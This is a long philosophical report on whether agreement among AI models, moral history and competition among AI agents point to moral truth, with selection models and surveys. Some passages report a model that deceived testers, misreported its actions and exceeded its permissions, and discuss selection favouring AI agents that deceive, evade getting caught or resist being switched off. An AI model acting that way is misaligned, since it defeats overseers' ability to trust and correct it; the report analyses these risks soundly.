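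Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether models have consistent preferences. They asked models to choose between outcomes and fitted a utility function, which assigns each outcome a value, to the choices. The preferences were surprisingly coherent, and more so in larger models. More capable models also had more similar preferences.

Coherence does not guarantee truth, as the example of Caligula shows, and some of the models' preferences are implausible as moral insights. In some cases, the models valued AI systems above humans. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), which discusses the same method, notes that researchers still dispute whether AI systems have values at all.

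*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 75 model configurations with human responses to the Moral Machine, an online study that asked people around the world how a self-driving car should act when it couldn't avoid harming someone. The models had between 0.27 billion and a trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Larger models were closer to the human preferences, with a rank correlation of −0.73 between model size and distance from those preferences. The distance was roughly proportional to size raised to the power −0.10, so a model a thousand times larger would be about half as far away.

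This result offers a simple explanation for agreement between large models. If they all come closer to the same human answers, they will also come closer to each other. Their match with human answers isn't exact, though. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, models tend to turn graded human preferences into almost absolute ones, and their judgements change with the language of the prompt.

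Models can also agree with each other more than people do. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), pairs of frontier models gave the same moral verdict 91.2 per cent of the time on average, compared with 88.1 per cent for human annotators. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.815 for the models and 0.755 for the humans, where 1 is perfect. The models also chose different reasons than the humans did. Reaching the same verdict for different reasons can be a sign of independent confirmation, but these models had probably learned many human verdicts from their training text.

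*Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) also suggests that models' moral answers are easily swayed. The study nudged nine models towards or away from a benchmark's answers. A score of 1 means that models yield equally in both directions, and a higher score means that they resist nudges away from those answers more than nudges towards them. The models scored 1.58 on factual questions but 1.04 on moral ones. On questions where at least seven of the nine had originally agreed, the factual score rose to 1.77 while the moral score was 0.94.

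More reasoning made GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, more likely to follow bad nudges that appealed to moral authority. It followed them about 10 per cent of the time at baseline, 32 per cent when it reasoned briefly and 56 per cent when it could reason at length. Newer models may do better, but a consensus that yields equally to good and bad pressure is poor evidence of moral truth.

Agreement between models is stronger evidence when their judgements are more independent. Suppose a yes-or-no moral question starts at even odds and each model has a 70 per cent chance of answering it correctly. If nine independent models gave the same answer, the odds that it was right would be about 2,000 to one. If all nine had absorbed the answer from the same text, the odds would be seven to three, the same as for one model. If debunking shows that human moral opinions are no better than guesses,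 a model that learned from them has only a 50 per cent chance of being right, and adding more such models would not improve the odds.

### What a better test would need

A better test would need agents that formed their moral views without learning human ones or being rewarded for agreeing with humans. Deleting moral passages from the training text probably wouldn't be enough. Dale and Saad doubt that developers could find every premise of a debunking argument in a large dataset, and moral attitudes are likely to be even harder to remove, because they affect how people describe almost anything. Researchers might have to let agents develop in simulated worlds that contain no human writing.

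Those worlds would also have to reward different behaviour. If they all rewarded cooperation with neighbours, agreement about cooperation might reflect only the rewards, as it did in the colonies that relied on traders. Agreement on a view would be stronger evidence for it if agents reached it separately in many worlds, including some where acting on it left them with fewer copies. Impartial benevolence would be a good view to test. If reason leads to it, as de Lazari-Radek and Singer believe, agents that reason well should tend to accept it even where selection works against it. If they repeatedly settled on something else, that would count against this claim about reason.

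The researchers would need to decide in advance how much agreement to expect if there were no moral truth. They would also need to identify the agents' moral judgements without assuming that moral judgements must resemble ours. If they translated an agent's word as "wrong" only when the agent applied it to cruelty and theft, they would guarantee some of the agreement they were looking for.

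## Does moral history show convergence on the truth?

Human history offers a rough version of the test that simulated worlds might one day provide. Societies with very different religions and institutions have outlawed slavery and come to disapprove of torture and conquest. If they reached these views separately, the explanation might be that they all found the same truth. Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, uses this history to argue for moral realism:

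1. Over centuries, societies across the world have moved towards liberal values on many separate issues.
2. These changes fit together too well to be chance, and neither evolution nor culture explains them.
3. The best remaining explanation is that people are gradually discovering that liberal values are correct.

Huemer uses "liberal" broadly, for people who regard everyone as moral equals, respect the dignity of individuals and oppose gratuitous violence and coercion. He thinks almost every ethicist today is a liberal in this sense.

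### Huemer's evidence

In the small-scale societies that Huemer cites, between 10 and 30 per cent of people were killed by others. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about three. Aristotle saw nothing wrong with waging war to capture slaves, but slavery is now illegal in every country. By modern standards, no country was a democracy in 1800, and about half were when Huemer wrote. He struggles to think of any issue on which attitudes have moved the other way.

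A crude calculation shows why he rules out chance. He lists nine issues: war, murder, slavery, democracy, women's suffrage, segregation, torture, execution and colonisation. If each had been equally likely to move in either direction, independently of the others, the probability of all nine moving in the liberal direction would have been 1 in 512.

However, the result depends on which issues are listed. Forethought points out that people easily overlook moral decline, partly because it is often taboo to say that an accepted practice is a step backwards. A utilitarian might add the growth of imprisonment and of factory farming, which didn't exist in 1900 and by 2025 accounted for the slaughter of over 70 billion land animals. With those two added, nine of eleven issues moved the right way, and a result at least that good would occur by chance about once in 31 tries. Even odds of 512 to one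 are evidence only against nine independent chance changes, because a single cause unrelated to moral truth could have moved all nine issues.

Huemer considers whether evolution could explain the spread of liberal values. If these values had always helped people reproduce, they should have spread long before recorded history. If they never helped, selection explains only the older, illiberal values, which helps Huemer's case because debunking arguments then discredit those older values. If they began to help recently, they would have had to spread through births, and there is no reason to think that American racists suddenly started having fewer children in the 1960s. Culture can change fast enough, but saying that the culture changed only restates what needs explaining. Industrialisation might have made slavery unprofitable, but Huemer thinks it would be a large coincidence if unrelated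 causes were also spreading votes for women and discrediting torture.

Huemer's own explanation relies on reformers, who see their society's moral errors a little more clearly than their neighbours do, though rarely all the way to the truth. John Locke, for example, argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists. Once people had accepted religious tolerance, they could see the case for extending it to atheists. Huemer thinks reformers tend to prevail because they are more rational than their opponents and more likely to hold influential positions, such as writer or professor. But that influence would spread any view that writers and professors favoured, including a false one.

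He claims that if human moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, and slavery is unjust, then abolition was to be expected, not that the injustice of slavery caused it. The argument therefore depends on the tendency towards accuracy, which he supports by comparing moral insight with our knowledge of mathematics. *The dynamics of moral progress*, which also discusses abolition, argues that the main cause was change in the social, economic and epistemic conditions in which people made moral judgements, rather than new insights by particular individuals.

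### What surveys of values show

Much of Huemer's evidence concerns laws and death rates. The World Values Survey has collected people's own reports of their values in many countries since 1981. According to Forethought's summary, the main pattern is that societies generally become more secular in their values, and put more weight on self-expression and less on survival, as they industrialise and then move to knowledge-based economies.

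Societies can move in the same direction without getting closer together, though. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, analysed the survey's data from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022, covering 406,185 people and 40 questions. The spread of countries' average answers tended to grow over time on 27 of the 40 questions. It grew by 141 per cent on whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 42 per cent on whether children should learn obedience. When the survey first reached Australia and Pakistan, 39 per cent of Australians and 32 per cent of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. In the latest results the figures were 18 and 49 per cent.

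Those two countries moved in opposite directions, but other places diverged while moving in the same direction. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada between 2000 and about 2020, and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. Both became more liberal, but the gap between them grew by half. Huemer could reply that Hong Kong is changing in the same way as Canada and is just further behind. If both trends continued in a straight line, Canada would reach the top of the scale in about 20 years and Hong Kong would then start to catch up. But any two places that keep rising on a scale with a maximum will eventually converge, so this would be poor evidence that they had found the same truth.

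Jackson and Medvedev also found that values converged within regions. The association between living close together and having similar values rose from 0.16 to 0.35, where 0 means no association. Wealth was a stronger predictor, at 0.59 in the latest wave. But growing richer seems to have made Western countries more tolerant without doing the same for most others. This counts against the idea that prosperity leads everyone to liberal values, although the data don't establish what caused the changes.

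The findings leave part of Huemer's first premise intact. Forty years is a short period in a trend he traces over centuries, and values have diverged most on disputed matters such as divorce, abortion and euthanasia. Agreement looks most complete on slavery, a question societies have already settled. Divergence has also slowed. The World Values Survey began its eighth wave in January 2024 and planned to continue until 2026, and the European Values Study's *Survey 2026* began fieldwork in December 2025. The new data should show whether the slowdown has lasted.

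### A rival explanation from self-interest

Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, proposes a common cause for Huemer's trend that doesn't involve moral truth. Most people dislike being bullied, robbed or attacked, so when majorities gain enough power they establish rules that protect them. Those rules are roughly what Huemer calls liberal values.

Cofnas thinks a shift towards equality happened once before. In every society of nomadic foragers that anthropologists have observed, he reports, adult men refuse to take direct orders from one another, and the band must share the meat of large animals. He infers that early humans lived under dominant males, as chimpanzees do, until the others joined forces against them. Farming later produced populations too large for everyone to keep watch on would-be rulers, and militarised hierarchies conquered their egalitarian neighbours.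 On this account, the modern trend is partly a return to older values. This is a problem for Huemer, who thinks people began with badly mistaken values and improved. Foragers' brutality to outsiders fits his view, but it gives him little support because Cofnas's explanation predicts it too.

Demands for equality then spread from group to group. In 1780 Bett, an enslaved woman later known as Elizabeth Freeman, heard a reading of the Massachusetts constitution, which declared all men free and equal. She sued for her freedom and won. If the white revolutionaries had discovered a moral truth about equality, Cofnas asks, why didn't they apply it to slaves? He thinks self-interest explains the revolutionaries' demands better than moral discovery does, and that it can also explain Bett's.

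Self-interest also accounts for some of the decline in violence. The murder rate in the United States has fallen by about half since the 1990s, and nobody thinks Americans used to approve of murder. Cofnas credits better policing and social controls. He makes a similar point about war, quoting a Yanomamö warrior from the Amazon who said his people were tired of fighting but couldn't trust their enemies to stop. To stop fighting, they needed a way to make peace and didn't have to learn that war is wrong.

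This explanation works less well where the powerful gave something up without being forced to. Huemer observes that Genghis Khan would have executed a Gandhi, whereas the British had enough conscience for peaceful protest to affect them. Cofnas explains such cases by empathy. People sympathise with those they live among, and as policing makes violence rarer, the violence that remains shocks them more. He adds that empathy's evolutionary origin undermines the moral beliefs based on it, since empathy evolved to help relatives and partners in cooperation. Realists can again reply that if suffering makes cruelty wrong, a feeling that responds to suffering will often point to real wrongs. This part of Cofnas's case is therefore only as strong as the general debunking argument.

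He claims only that realism and anti-realism both predict the trend, so the trend supports neither. Hopster (2019) goes further in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, arguing that the historical record fits anti-realism better. Attitudes to foreigners give some support to this stronger claim. The United States spends less than one per cent of its federal budget on foreign aid, and in a 2017 survey that Cofnas cites, 57 per cent of likely voters thought this was too much and 6 per cent too little. Equality has advanced furthest for people who can vote, strike or riot, as one would expect if self-interest were driving it. Huemer can fairly say that giving too little is better than conquest and enslavement, which earlier societies celebrated. Still, history shows little convergence on the duty that the colony's founders believed in, to help distant strangers who can never repay.

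### Can self-interest lead to moral truth?

Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, agrees that Cofnas defeats Huemer's argument if moral facts are non-natural and independent of attitudes. But he thinks the same history supports a different theory, with roots in Hobbes, on which moral truths are truths about how people can best achieve their own ends. If oppression provokes revolts that eventually harm the oppressors too, people who pursue their long-term interests will move towards liberal values. In that case, self-interest tracks moral truth, contrary to what Cofnas assumes.

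Theories that derive fairness from self-interest do so in different ways. David Gauthier starts from people who compete for scarce goods and harm one another, for example by polluting. Each would gain from an agreement to limit the harm, but they can expect everyone to accept it freely only if its terms are fair. Arvan starts from the uncertainty of a single life. People can't predict what they will want or need decades from now, and those who kill, steal or lie often bring disaster on themselves, so it is prudent to avoid that risk by dealing fairly with others. Arvan argues that because these theories propose different mechanisms, studying how reforms came about could confirm some and count against others.

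Arvan calls his theory realist, but he also says that the moral truths it describes depend on agents' stances, which makes it a form of anti-realism by this report's definition. The theory also has difficulty with people who benefit from oppression. Arvan concedes that some kings and slaveholders may have benefited from it all their lives, and that this raises the question of whether moral norms apply to everyone in all circumstances.

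The evidence Arvan appeals to would not settle the matter either. It might confirm that liberal rules serve most people's long-term interests, but someone who thinks those rules are only useful would predict the same events. Arvan compares his case to gravitation, where every observation that fits the theory helps to confirm it. But the identification of morality with self-interest has to rest on separate philosophical arguments.

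Naturalist realism may fare better, since Railton's mechanism, unrest among people whose interests a society ignores, is close to the one Cofnas describes. Arvan doubts that naturalism is a separate option. He argues that naturalists must explain why anyone ought to act on the natural facts, and that they will have to appeal to either a non-natural "ought" or self-interest.

Non-naturalists are in a weaker position. Leffler (2024), in *Contingency, sociality, and moral progress*, extends Street's dilemma to them, arguing that moral progress shows that our attitudes depend on contingent social and psychological factors. If those factors are unrelated to non-natural moral facts, they are unlikely to produce moral knowledge. If they are related, non-naturalists must include the relation in their explanation of progress, and Leffler doubts that any good explanation of this kind is available.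 Sauer, in *Moral Teleology*, argues that realism can't account for moral progress.

### Would the trend continue?

Forethought gives several reasons not to expect further improvements, even if the past changes were improvements. One is that people today, like the colony's descendants, tend to approve of the trend that formed them. Huemer answers a similar worry by comparing moral beliefs with the belief that the Earth is 4.5 billion years old. Most people accept that figure because their culture taught it to them, but they still know it because the culture got it by a reliable method. The comparison would help more if moral reformers had evidence for their method like the astronomer's successful predictions.

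Forethought offers three other explanations of why values converged, none of which implies that they will keep improving:

- **One contingent wave.** If China had industrialised first, modern values might be less individualistic, and if Germany had won the Second World War, they might be more authoritarian. Britain pressed many countries to abolish the slave trade and slavery, so those abolitions weren't independent discoveries. Like language models trained on the same text, such countries count for less than their number suggests.
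- **Economic conditions.** Liberal societies may have done better in post-industrial economies. That advantage could disappear if AI systems take over the work and human labour loses its economic value. Workers would also lose the threat of a strike, which helped win many of the reforms on Huemer's side of the ledger.
- **Pressure to conform.** Countries that trade with one another and want to avoid war have reason to adopt similar values, or at least to profess them. Hopster, as Cofnas reports his view, thinks conformity within a global culture explains much of the convergence, and that it is partly an accident that this culture is liberal at present.

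Past progress also depended heavily on wronged people speaking for themselves, which hens and future people can't do. According to Cofnas, the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell point out that concern for animals has spread without any protest by animals, which is a counterexample to the idea that only pressure from the wronged works. But the number of animals in factory farms grew enormously over the same period, so this concern has done little to stop the practice that affects most of them.

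Present agreement may also be shallower than it looks, because health, wealth and autonomy, which nearly everyone values, are useful for almost any purpose. Forethought compares reflection to a long walk. Two people whose headings differ by one degree would be 17 centimetres apart after ten metres and about a mile and three-quarters apart after a hundred miles. In its example, one person thinks wellbeing is pleasure and another thinks it is the satisfaction of preferences. Both want to cure diseases now, but with far more powerful technology, the first might aim for a state of undifferentiated bliss that contains hardly any preferences, which the second might regard as a loss.

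### When moral concern widens, and when it narrows

Buchanan and Powell, as Cofnas describes their theory, predict when people will extend moral concern to outsiders, which is one kind of moral progress. Neighbouring groups could endanger our ancestors by bringing disease, competing for scarce resources, attacking, or undermining the beliefs that held a group together. They could also be useful for trade or finding mates. Buchanan and Powell think selection therefore gave humans a flexible moral psychology, which leads people to develop moralities that mostly protect their own group when outsiders seem threatening, and more inclusive ones when life is safer and more prosperous.

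Huemer considered a simpler idea of this kind, a gene that makes people liberal when they are secure. He objected that our ancestors had almost no experience of advanced, prosperous societies, so selection couldn't have prepared them for one. Buchanan and Powell's version avoids this objection, because our ancestors did meet both dangerous and useful neighbours. But another of his objections still applies, which is that aristocrats were wealthy and secure and still oppressed everyone else. Cofnas similarly observes that men oppressed women because women had less power, not because men saw them as a dangerous outside group. Safety may be necessary for concern to widen, but it isn't enough.

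If the theory is right, the widening is reversible. An epidemic, famine or war could narrow people's concern again without anyone finding a flaw in the arguments for including outsiders. So could a politician who convinced people that harmless outsiders were a threat, since the psychology responds to how dangerous outsiders appear. A realist might say that fear distorts moral judgement and that safe people judge more accurately, much as Parfit believed that humanity was overcoming the distortions evolution had left in its moral beliefs. But someone who thinks people owe most to their own group could say that comfort distorts moral judgement and that danger reminds people of their real duties. The theory explains why each holds their view, but not which view is right.

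It also covers only agents with this inherited psychology. Uploaded people might keep it at first, but copying and selection could change it. AI systems need not have it at all, and if they don't, prosperity alone would give no reason to expect their concern for outsiders to grow.

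## Would competition among AI agents select for moral accuracy?

AI systems may lack the inherited psychology that makes people more generous when they feel safe, but competition could still change what they value. If agents with more accurate moral beliefs were copied more often or came to control more resources, the population's moral beliefs would become more accurate without anyone planning it. Whether this happens depends on which traits help an agent get copied or gain resources.

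### How AI systems already undergo selection

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, uses biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. The members of a population must vary, later members must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. These conditions don't require genes. In Hendrycks's example, users left Internet Explorer for Chrome, and Microsoft then built a later browser on the technology behind Chrome.

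AI systems meet the same conditions for selection. Companies offer models with different abilities and behavior, users adopt some and drop others, and rivals imitate the ones that sell. New models resemble old ones because developers reuse architectures, data and training environments, and use existing models to help design and train new ones. Developers also test models before release and hold back those that fail.

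In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor, sometimes giving inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that it had nevertheless become better at finishing complex tasks. The model had improved in a way customers would pay for, even though it had become worse on the qualities the testers wanted.

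Despite the decision, OpenAI planned at the end of September to investigate the causes and keep refining the underlying model, which could contribute to later versions of GPT-6. Those versions may inherit its faults unless further training removes them.

In *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry would call this a "breeder" scenario, because humans decide what counts as success and control reproduction. They contrast it with an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment, and they think some current techniques are moving towards that. One example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests the result on benchmarks. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry objects that humans set all the benchmarks, so they still control what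 the system selects for. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answer in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that uncertainty about how close the danger is doesn't justify putting off precautions. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) want measurable thresholds, because otherwise regulators can't tell when a breeder scenario has become an ecosystem.

Human control doesn't guarantee that selection favours moral truth, because people can only select for what they recognise. Suppose testers are right about 70 per cent of yes-or-no moral questions and keep whichever agent agrees with them most. An agent that always gave the true answer would agree with them 70 per cent of the time, while one that copied their opinions would agree every time, so they would keep the copier. Testers who rewarded good arguments instead of agreement might do better, but they would also reward agents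 that were merely persuasive.

### The Price equation

The Price equation, which George Price published in 1972, gives the change in the average of any trait from one generation to the next. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives it in a form that suits AI systems. In words, the change has two parts. One is the selection term, which is positive when agents with more of the trait leave more successors. The other is the transmission term, which measures how much successors differ on average from the agents that produced them. In symbols:

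$$\Delta\bar{z} = \operatorname{Cov}\left(\frac{w}{\bar{w}},\, z\right) + \operatorname{E}\left[\frac{w}{\bar{w}}\,\Delta z\right]$$

Here *z* is an agent's level of the trait, *w* is its fitness (the number of successors it leaves), and a bar marks a population average. Cov is the covariance, which is negative when high values of one quantity tend to go with low values of the other. E is the average over the population, and Δ*z* is the difference in *z* between an agent and its successors.

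Suppose there is a moral truth, and that an agent's moral accuracy is the share of moral questions it gets right. Half the agents have an accuracy of 0.8 and a fitness of 1.0, and the other half have an accuracy of 0.4 and a fitness of 1.1. Every successor is an exact copy, so the transmission term is zero.

Average fitness is 1.05, so relative fitness is about 0.952 for the accurate agents and 1.048 for the others. The accurate agents are 0.048 below average in relative fitness and 0.2 above average in accuracy, and the reverse is true of the inaccurate agents. The product of these two deviations is about −0.0095 for both halves of the population, so the covariance is also about −0.0095, and mean accuracy falls from 0.600 to about 0.590.

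That seemingly small loss increases the ratio of inaccurate to accurate agents by a tenth in every generation. After fifty generations the ratio is about 117 to one, so accurate agents are under 1 per cent of the population, and mean accuracy is about 0.403. Fifty human generations would take more than a thousand years, but Hendrycks thinks that AI systems might get through several generations in minutes.

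If the accurate agents had a fitness of 1.1 and the others 1.0, mean accuracy would rise to about 0.610 in one generation, and the inaccurate agents would be under 1 per cent after fifty generations. This requires that being right about morality bring in more resources than it used. That could happen if buyers wanted agents with good moral judgement and could recognise it, or if other agents refused to deal with wrongdoers. Moral beliefs would also have to affect what agents did, since a belief that never changes behaviour can't directly change how many copies of an agent are made.

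Reasoning could also increase moral accuracy through the transmission term, without any change in fitness. Suppose again that inaccurate agents leave a tenth more successors, but that in each generation good arguments convert some of their successors to accurate beliefs, and nobody converts back. If the arguments convert one in 100 of these successors, the population settles at 11 per cent accurate. If they convert one in 22, it settles at half accurate. Above one in 11, the accurate type takes over. With a fitness gap of only 1 per cent, converting slightly less than one in 100 would be enough for the accurate type to take over. So deliberate reflection can overcome selection only if it changes minds quickly compared with the fitness gap, and mostly in the right direction.

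Harris's own model gives reasons to take the transmission term seriously. Mutations to DNA are small and random, but an AI system that designs its successor may make large changes in one step. Harris models this as a tree of programs, in which each program designs its descendants and people decide how much computing power each descendant gets. Fitness in this model doesn't have to rise over time and can fall towards zero, because a successful program may design poor successors.

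He then adds the assumptions that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some fixed chance of making an exact, "locked" copy of itself. The population then concentrates on the highest fitness that any program in the tree can reach. This result doesn't depend on moral accuracy, so if the people handing out computing power don't reward accuracy, the population ends up with whatever level its fittest programs happen to have.

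Harris also shows that if people allocate computing power partly according to how useful a system seems, selection will favour deception as well as usefulness. He suggests rewarding performance on well-defined computational tasks instead of relying on human judgement. This might work for programming or arithmetic, but nobody has an objective test of moral accuracy.

### Why moral accuracy might not pay

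Hendrycks expects competition to favour agents with weak moral constraints. He compares an agent that must never break the law with one that must only avoid getting caught. The second can do everything the first can, and sometimes more. It may rarely break the law, but it has an advantage whenever doing so helps. Firms that use such agents grow faster, and others copy them. He also expects agents to spread if they appear more useful than they are, are hard to switch off, or acquire power. He calls such behaviour selfish, meaning that it spreads an agent's own information at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends this.

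Hendrycks says the hope that smarter agents will be more moral depends on three assumptions: reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans when AI systems apply them, and agents that know them act on them. The second assumption concerns human safety, not accuracy. A powerful utilitarian system might conclude that replacing people with AI systems was the most efficient way to increase pleasure. If utilitarianism were true, selection for moral accuracy would favour that system, and humans would lose everything. So Hendrycks's warning that competition may harm people doesn't by itself show that competition makes agents less accurate about morality. His argument about weak constraints comes closer to showing this, if morality requires some of the constraints that agents drop.

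In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich reply that Hendrycks's argument isn't compelling as it stands, because evolution can be more or less Darwinian. The more that intelligent planners direct it, the less it resembles the natural selection that produced lions. People bred dogs to be friendly, for example, even though aggression can help a wild animal. This is a good objection as long as developers control reproduction, as OpenAI did in its decision about GPT-6.1 Astra. It weakens if competition pushes developers to accept agents that get results by bending rules. The objection also shows only that selection needn't favour selfishness, not that it would favour true moral beliefs.

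Jim Buhler, who writes about the long-term future, imagines two states competing to settle space. Denmark wants to do what is objectively best, which is to maximise the amount of something good minus the amount of something bad. France only wants to occupy as much territory as possible. Denmark has to divide its effort between expanding and making sure that its settlements do more good than harm, while France can put all its effort into expanding. Buhler infers that states pursuing the good will tend to fall behind, which is one reason he doubts that advanced civilisations would meet all seven of his conditions for acting on moral truth.

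The size of the loss depends on how long the race lasts. Suppose the two states start with equal territory, and France's grows by 10 per cent a decade and Denmark's by 9. After a thousand years France has about two and a half times as much as Denmark. If by then they have settled everything within reach and they respect each other's borders, Denmark keeps 29 per cent of their combined territory. If France then attacks, its greater resources will probably matter more than they did in the race.

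Buhler recognises that his conclusion depends on how close the moral truth is to the goals that best promote expansion. If the moral truth were that the universe should contain as many happy beings as possible, Denmark would also have a strong reason to expand fast. He doubts the truth is anything like this. He may be right, but his example supports his conclusion only if we already have some idea of what the moral truth requires.

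### Errors too small for buyers to notice

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) uses an economic model to examine whether markets would discipline badly behaved agents. In the model, firms use machines that run on electricity. Each machine's software contains a number, *h*. The machine uses its first *h* units of output to build copies of itself, including its software, and uses the rest to make goods for people. People control the electricity, so they can always unplug a machine. The software that serves them best has *h* = 1, because each machine then replaces itself exactly once and everything else it makes is for them.

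Sometimes a copying error produces a machine with a higher *h*, which builds more machines and fewer goods. If buyers can read the software, prices can keep these machines from spreading, because the faulty machines sell for nothing and firms have no reason to give them enough electricity to multiply. If buyers can't tell machines apart, faulty ones get as much electricity as the others and spread.

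Ely and Szentes focus mainly on the case between these, where buyers see an imperfect signal of how many copies a machine's producer made. They conclude that however accurate the signal is, the economy has only one stable outcome, in which machines build only machines and people get no goods.

For example, suppose the signal can be wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction, and that errors become steadily rarer towards those limits. A standard machine never produces a signal above 1.1, so buyers scrap the copies of any machine that does. A machine with *h* = 1.05 makes 5 per cent more copies than a standard one, but buyers catch it 12.5 per cent of the time, so it dies out. A machine with *h* = 1.01 makes 1 per cent more copies, and buyers catch it only 0.5 per cent of the time, so its numbers grow by about half a per cent each generation and double roughly every 140 generations.

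But the result depends on how the errors are distributed. If every error between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would catch the machine with *h* = 1.01 about 5 per cent of the time, and scrapping its copies would be enough to stop it. The proof assumes that the probability density of errors falls smoothly to zero at the limits. Without this, even the smallest faults can be too risky to spread. The model also assumes that machines install their own software on whatever they build. A developer who installed software from a checked master copy would prevent the inheritance that selection needs.

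The machines in this model have no moral beliefs, but the result suggests a problem for anyone who checks agents' moral judgement. The checks would be noisy, and an agent that gave slightly too much weight to its own copies would pass almost all of them. That kind of error would also leave an agent with more copies. Over many generations, such errors could take a population far from the moral truth, even if no generation looked much worse than the one before.

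### Does power require good philosophy?

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about philosophy and AI, offered Buhler a reason for optimism, which is that a civilisation might not be able to become truly powerful unless it can do philosophy well and is generally motivated by the results. Philosophy helped the West become dominant by inventing logic and science, and it may produce other useful ideas. If the same ability also reveals moral truths, competition would favour civilisations that find them. Dai said he was very uncertain about this and about what doing philosophy consists of.

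Buhler said the suggestion partly changed his mind, but he objected that it assumes a moral truth exists and philosophers can find it, and power makes neither more likely. Another participant in the discussion doubted that the West's rise supports the idea, since it involved genocide in the Americas, colonisation and two world wars, and the treatment of farmed animals got worse. Logic and science gave Western states better ships, guns and medicines, so they may have won because they understood the physical world, even if they understood morality no better than the people they conquered.

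Buhler thinks Dai's suggestion would also require the orthogonality thesis to be almost completely false. The thesis, proposed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is that more or less any level of intelligence can in principle go with more or less any final goal. But Dai could accept the thesis and still be right, because it implies only that a brilliant agent with bad values is possible, not that such agents arise often or win. One person who replied to Buhler suggested that the thesis could hold for some processes that produce agents and fail for others, such as natural selection.

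A more specific difficulty is that selection may favor skill in reasoning without favoring agents that act on the moral truths they discover. Suppose this skill raises an agent's fitness from 1.0 to 1.2, and acting on those truths lowers it by a tenth, to 1.08. Skilled moral agents then replace unskilled ones, as Dai hopes. But any skilled agents that ignore the moral conclusions keep a fitness of 1.2. Starting from equal numbers, they would outnumber the moral agents by almost 200 to one after fifty generations.

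Dai's suggestion therefore depends on the skill and the motivation occurring together. They might, because an agent that ignored its own inconvenient conclusions might also ignore useful ones, such as those about which risks to take. But agents can probably learn to treat ethics as a special case, since moral errors, unlike errors in logic and science, may not cause failures that the agent notices.

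### Patient altruists

Another argument for optimism is that impartial altruists would invest more than selfish people, so their share of resources would grow. Selfish people tend to spend much of what they have on themselves while they are alive. Someone who cares impartially about everyone, including people who will live centuries from now, has no reason to prefer spending now just because it is sooner.

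Suppose both groups start with equal wealth and earn 5 per cent a year. The selfish group spends 3 per cent of its wealth each year, so its wealth grows by about 2 per cent. The patient altruists spend 1 per cent, so theirs grows by about 4 per cent. After a century the altruists have about seven times as much as the selfish group. If future people matter as much as present ones, selection would in this case have favoured the agents who were right about that.

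But this mechanism favors patient agents in general, not only altruists. An agent that wants as many copies of itself as possible in a million years will save as carefully as an altruist, and so will one that wants to fill the galaxy with monuments. Even ordinary selfish agents may be patient if they live indefinitely, since an agent that expects to be alive in a thousand years has its own reason to save.

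Altruists may also have good reasons to spend early. Help that arrives in a century is no use to a stranger who is starving today. But an altruist who gives away a tenth of her wealth each year while earning 5 per cent will soon have little left, as happened to the colony's givers, who gave away a tenth of what they produced. Altruists who keep postponing help win the competition, but they must eventually spend to do any good, and selection works against them once they start. Saving also increases influence only where others respect property, because a less patient agent may seize the fortune of a patient altruist who has no army.

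### Compete first, pursue values later

If saving resources helps any agent with long-term aims, competition may stop favoring some values over others. A sufficiently capable agent will see that losing resources now will make its goals harder to achieve later, whatever they are. It can therefore compete just as a purely competitive agent would, then use what it gains for its goals once it is secure. For example, a country could expand exactly as its rival does and put the territory to good use afterwards. Agents with different values would then compete equally well, and their shares of the population would reflect their starting positions and luck.

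This separation of values from competition would not select for moral accuracy. In the earlier example, if both types have a fitness of 1.0, the covariance is zero and mean accuracy stays at 0.600. Agents would keep the moral beliefs they began with, whether true or false. This is still good news for a pessimist, because nothing would remove the accurate agents.

The objection to Denmark's plan is that it works only if the people or machines that eventually control Denmark's territory still want what Denmark wants. Denmark must therefore check the values of each new generation and avoid improvements whose effects on values it can't predict. A state that doesn't care what values its successors have can skip the checks. Suppose checking reduces growth by 1 per cent in each generation. A lineage that checks and starts with half the population will have under 1 per cent of it after 500 generations.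 If the lineage skips the checks and 1 per cent of its successors lose its values in each generation, the part that keeps those values shrinks just as fast.

History gives this objection some support. Countries have lost control of colonies and mercenaries they created, yet some of those colonies became very influential and gave their parent countries more influence too. The societies that policed their members' beliefs most strictly haven't become the most powerful. Competition may therefore favour moderately stable values over the most stable ones possible, which would leave some continuing change for selection to work on.

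Defenders of separation can answer that people are unusually bad at passing on their values because they die and can't read each other's minds. Software can copy itself exactly and verify the copy with very little computation. Harris's result relies on this kind of locked copy. But a lineage that makes only exact copies will fall behind rivals that redesign themselves. Checking a redesigned successor is much harder, because the parent has to predict the behaviour of something that may be cleverer than it is. So the argument depends on whether checking takes less effort as agents become more capable. If the effort falls quickly enough, the total loss will be limited and accurate agents can survive indefinitely.

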